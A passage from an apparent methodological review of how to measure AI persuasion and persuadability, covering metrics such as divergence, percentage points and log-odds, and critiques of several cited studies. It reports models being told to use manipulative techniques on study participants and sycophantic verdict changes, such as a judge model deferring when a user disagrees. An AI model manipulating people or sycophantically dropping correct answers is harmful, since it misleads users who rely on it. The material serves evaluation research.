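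The Jensen-Shannon divergence also gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones, because for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of the size of the shift. Suppose one persuader moves all of its listeners from 0.45 to 0.55, while another moves a fifth of them from 0.25 to 0.75 and has no effect on the rest. Both produce an average rise of 10 percentage points, but the second persuader's average divergence is about five times as high.

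### Ceilings and starting beliefs

A credence of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, while a credence of 0.50 can rise by up to 0.50. People who already support a policy will therefore seem harder to persuade than undecided people, even if both groups give the argument the same weight. Comparing the groups' average d is fair only after adjusting for starting beliefs, for example by comparing people within the same narrow band. Dividing each rise by the largest possible rise, as z does, is another adjustment, but it can overcorrect. In the earlier comparison of three priors, the same evidence gave a higher z from 0.95 than from 0.50.

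Moore and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model argue against whichever side a person leaned toward, which left everyone at least 50 points of room to move. But this design can make random variation look like persuasion. Suppose a person's settled view is 50, but their ratings vary by 10 points either way. If they first say 60, the model argues against the statement, and their next rating will be 10 points lower on average. If they first say 40, the model argues for the statement, and their next rating will rise by the same amount on average. Both changes would count as persuasion even though the model had no effect.

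A control group can show whether discussing a statement changes people's ratings of it. People in the control group rated the original statement but discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The model changed people's ratings significantly more when it discussed the statement itself, although, judging from the published totals, the control group had only nine people.

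*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, separately measured whether people who were neutral or already leaned toward the model's goal became more convinced, and whether people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Each result is an odds ratio relative to people who read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. On public policy, the model strengthened beliefs more often than the cards did, and explicitly telling it to use manipulative techniques made no significant difference.

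Splitting people this way keeps the study from comparing supporters with opponents, but each group still has ceiling and threshold problems. Someone who starts at 100 cannot become more convinced. Like any flip rate, the count of opponents who cross the midpoint leaves out large moves that stop short of it. Random assignment makes these problems about equally common in each condition, so they affect comparisons between countries or topics more than comparisons between the model and the cards.

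### The case for percentage points

Percentage points are often the right unit for measuring the consequences of persuasion. Suppose 1,000 users ask a model the same yes-or-no question, and it answers "Yes" with a probability equal to its credence. Raising that credence from 0.50 to 0.80 produces 300 more "Yes" answers on average. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.987 produces 37 more, although the log-odds change is the same. If the model instead always gives the more probable answer, its credence no longer predicts how many answers will change, and researchers have to count the changes.

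The difference d also tracks expected payoffs, as in the earlier example of a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true. It can also measure the effect on the many decisions that depend on a threshold. Suppose users act on a claim when its probability passes their own threshold, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rise from p to q then changes the decisions of users whose thresholds lie between p and q, and their share of all users is q − p, or d. But d would be misleading if most thresholds were close to 0, as they might be when screening for a dangerous disease, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 could then change more decisions than one from 0.50 to 0.80.

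Another advantage of d is that its average equals the change in the average probability. For example, if two Bayesians with priors of 0.50 and 0.95 both receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, their probabilities rise by 0.300 and 0.037, an average of 0.169. Their average probability rises by the same amount, from 0.725 to 0.894.

With log-odds, the average change across people can differ from the change in the log-odds of their average probability. Each person's log-odds rise by 1.39, but the log-odds of the average probability rise by only 1.16, from 0.97 to 2.13. The gap is much wider in a polarised group. If half the people start at 0.05 and half at 0.95, the same evidence quadruples everyone's odds but raises the average probability only from 0.50 to 0.58, which multiplies the odds by less than 1.4.

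The odds ratios in the DeepMind study are affected by noncollapsibility, which means that a group's odds ratio can differ from its members' even when every member has the same one. If talking to the model quadrupled every person's odds of changing their mind, the group's odds ratio would be below 4 unless everyone had been equally likely to change their mind without the conversation. A lower odds ratio for one topic could therefore arise just because people varied more in how open they were to changing their minds about it.

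Even a correctly calculated average can describe hardly anyone. Moore and colleagues asked people for a new rating after each of the model's messages and grouped them by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 people moved by about 4 points on average and another group of 40 moved by about 44, which gives an overall average of 23. The second group moved a lot early in the conversation and then partly drifted back, which ratings taken only before and after would have missed. The clustering method will divide even a smooth range of people into groups, so these results don't prove that there are two kinds of listener, but they are a good reason to publish the distribution along with the mean.

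### Advice of stated accuracy

When researchers state how strong the evidence is, they can check whether a model changed its mind more than the evidence justified. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They measured the model's confidence in its choice using token probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictitious model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers made this adviser agree, disagree or give no answer, and they either showed or hid the first model's original answer. Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

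The standard of comparison is an ideal Bayesian observer that starts with the model's own confidence. Advice from an adviser with accuracy a should multiply the odds on the recommended option by a/(1 − a). If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds on the model's answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, or 63% confidence. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%. The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, although the model was told in the prompt that both had been trained on the same data.

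Showing Gemma its first answer made it much less likely to change that answer. It changed 32.5% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, though it contained no new information about the question.

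The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. In an easier task, where Gemma had to pick the even number, it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six newer open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A persuasion study that leaves the first answer in the conversation therefore measures the model's attachment to that answer as well as its response to the argument.

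Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's, compared with 1.095 times for supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues take this asymmetry as evidence against a simple sycophancy explanation, because they would expect sycophancy to exaggerate the effect of both kinds of advice.

But the ratios compare changes in probability, which can't exceed 100%, and that ceiling can produce much of the asymmetry. Suppose a model is 90% confident and gives an adviser with 80% accuracy twice the proper weight in log-odds, whether the adviser agrees or disagrees. If the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 69% but falls to 36%, which is 2.6 times the correct change. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 97.3% but rises to 99.3%, which is only 1.28 times the correct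 change. The reported ratio for supporting advice is even lower than 1.28, so some of the asymmetry may be real, but it is probably smaller than the two ratios suggest.

The points at which Gemma changed its answer are stronger evidence of overreaction. An ideal observer switches to the adviser's option when its own initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy, so its thresholds are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for advisers that are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not when its confidence was below 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. In log-odds, the adviser's disagreement shifted Gemma's confidence by about 1.21, 2.44 and 3.18, while the correct shifts were 0, 0.41 and 0.85. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information on a question with two options, so the shift of 1.21 is a mistake on any measure. Part of that shift may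 come from simply mentioning an option, which Yao and colleagues found could sway models without any adviser.

The larger Gemma model and GPT-4o, both now old, showed the same two biases. People may make the opposite mistake with advice. In two experiments in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 participants used seven artificial advisers less than they could have.

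### Resistance to false claims

Many studies measure only whether a model holds on to a right answer. In their persuasion study, Huang and colleagues argued for the wrong answer over four rounds and checked the model's answer after each one. Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which a model went from right to wrong. Averaged over questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.7, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.3 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.5. Larger models were not always more resistant. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 32.5.

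The study used log-probabilities only to see whether "Yes" or "No" was more likely, so a fall in the correct answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as full resistance. The published formula also divides by all the questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and then switched every correct answer would score 40, while a more resistant model that answered them all correctly and switched 65% would score 35. Dividing by the number of initially correct answers would avoid this misranking.

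Huang and colleagues then trained the models to recognise persuasive tactics and keep their answers. GPT-4o-mini's score on a test set rose from 60.1 to 98.6, but a system prompt telling it to maintain correct answers had already raised it to 95.0. Every message argued for a false answer, so a model that ignores all arguments could score as well as one that has learned to recognise bad ones.

### Comparing models with people

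One possible standard is that a model should be persuaded by the same arguments that persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models played the author of each post and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

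Agreement with the real authors was barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had succeeded, these models matched the authors in about 54% and 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

The models made a similar number of mistakes but of different kinds. When playing each post's author, GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%, as calculated from the published error rates. Gemini's rate fell to about 20% when the models instead predicted the author's reaction as outside observers, so the instruction to play the author raised its apparent persuadability by about 60 percentage points on the same posts and replies. A separate analysis replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a model's rating of belief change from 0 to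 100 and found much the same relations between features of the text and persuasion.

People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, while the models were more often persuaded by replies with similar vocabulary. The models accepted 24% of purely emotional appeals, compared with 42% for people, though such appeals made up only 1% of the replies.

These results don't show that the models reason badly, because the models were playing someone whose background they didn't know, and an argument that persuaded a Reddit user may have been a poor one. The results are more worrying for researchers who use models in place of people. Moore and colleagues found that a judge model scored the rating changes of ordinary prompted models as less human than those of a simulator with an explicit network of beliefs. When the persuader was deliberately naive, the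 prompted model moved about 8 points toward the persuader's side, while the simulator moved about 7 points away from it. Roy's divergence scores come entirely from models persuading models, so they may be a poor guide to how persuasive those models would be to people.

### Testing acceptance and resistance together

A low persuadability score can come from good judgment, stubbornness or confusion. Suttle and Lillis measured how often a model acting as judge sided with the better of two advocates, using arguments written by four models, three of which also served as judges. Each advocate would win half the time if skill made no difference, so the score is how far the win rates are from 50%, averaged over pairs of advocates. Chance also affects the score. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would give whichever advocate won more about 54% of the cases.

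Suttle and Lillis also tested giving a judge only an argument against its earlier verdict, and reversing the order of the two sides.

| Judge | Cases won by the favoured advocate | Changed its verdict after one argument (first verdict hidden) | Changed its verdict after one argument (first verdict shown) | Changed its verdict when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
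| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60% | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 69% | 76% | 59% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 77% | 58% |

GPT-5-nano accepted most one-sided arguments, and its verdict usually depended on which side came first, even though it looks like the least persuadable judge in the first column. It seems to have been unable to tell the stronger argument from the weaker one. GPT-5.1 has almost the same score in that column, but it mostly kept to its own view.

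Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict far more often when it could see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, since the conversation shows that the user disagrees. Researchers should therefore test models both with the first answer visible and with it hidden, instead of assuming that seeing it always makes a model less likely to change its verdict.

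A better test includes arguments that should succeed. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) used cases in which a model started with a wrong answer and heard the right one, and an equal number in which it started with the right answer and heard a wrong one. Models trained only to resist persuasion got better at keeping right answers but largely stopped accepting corrections. Models trained both to resist and to accept persuasion had the best overall accuracy. The previous section described the same trade-off, in which making models less deferential to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

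However, a model could do well on this balanced test without evaluating the arguments, because models are often less confident in their wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its wrong answers and 0.90 to its right ones, and any objection lowers its log-odds by 1.5. Its confidence in the wrong answers falls to 0.25, so it abandons them, while its confidence in the right answers falls to 0.67, so it keeps them. It gets a perfect score for both acceptance and resistance, even if no objection was valid.

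To rule this out, researchers can give the model a sound argument and a flawed one for the same conclusion, in separate conversations that start from the same credence. The two arguments should have similar length, tone and apparent source. If the sound argument moves the model from 0.50 to 0.90 and the flawed one moves it to 0.55, the 35-point difference comes from the content of the arguments. The test should include both true and false conclusions, so that a model can't do well just by knowing the answers. A sound argument for a false conclusion has to rest on genuine but misleading evidence, such as an old map with the wrong date for a bridge.

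Measuring persuadability also requires deciding which arguments are sound, and how persuasive an argument seems is a poor guide. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 22 debate participants by how persuasive they seemed and by the logical outcome of their arguments under formal rules, and found that the two rankings differed systematically. Mathematics is a convenient place to start because researchers can insert a single error into a valid proof and know exactly which version a model should accept.
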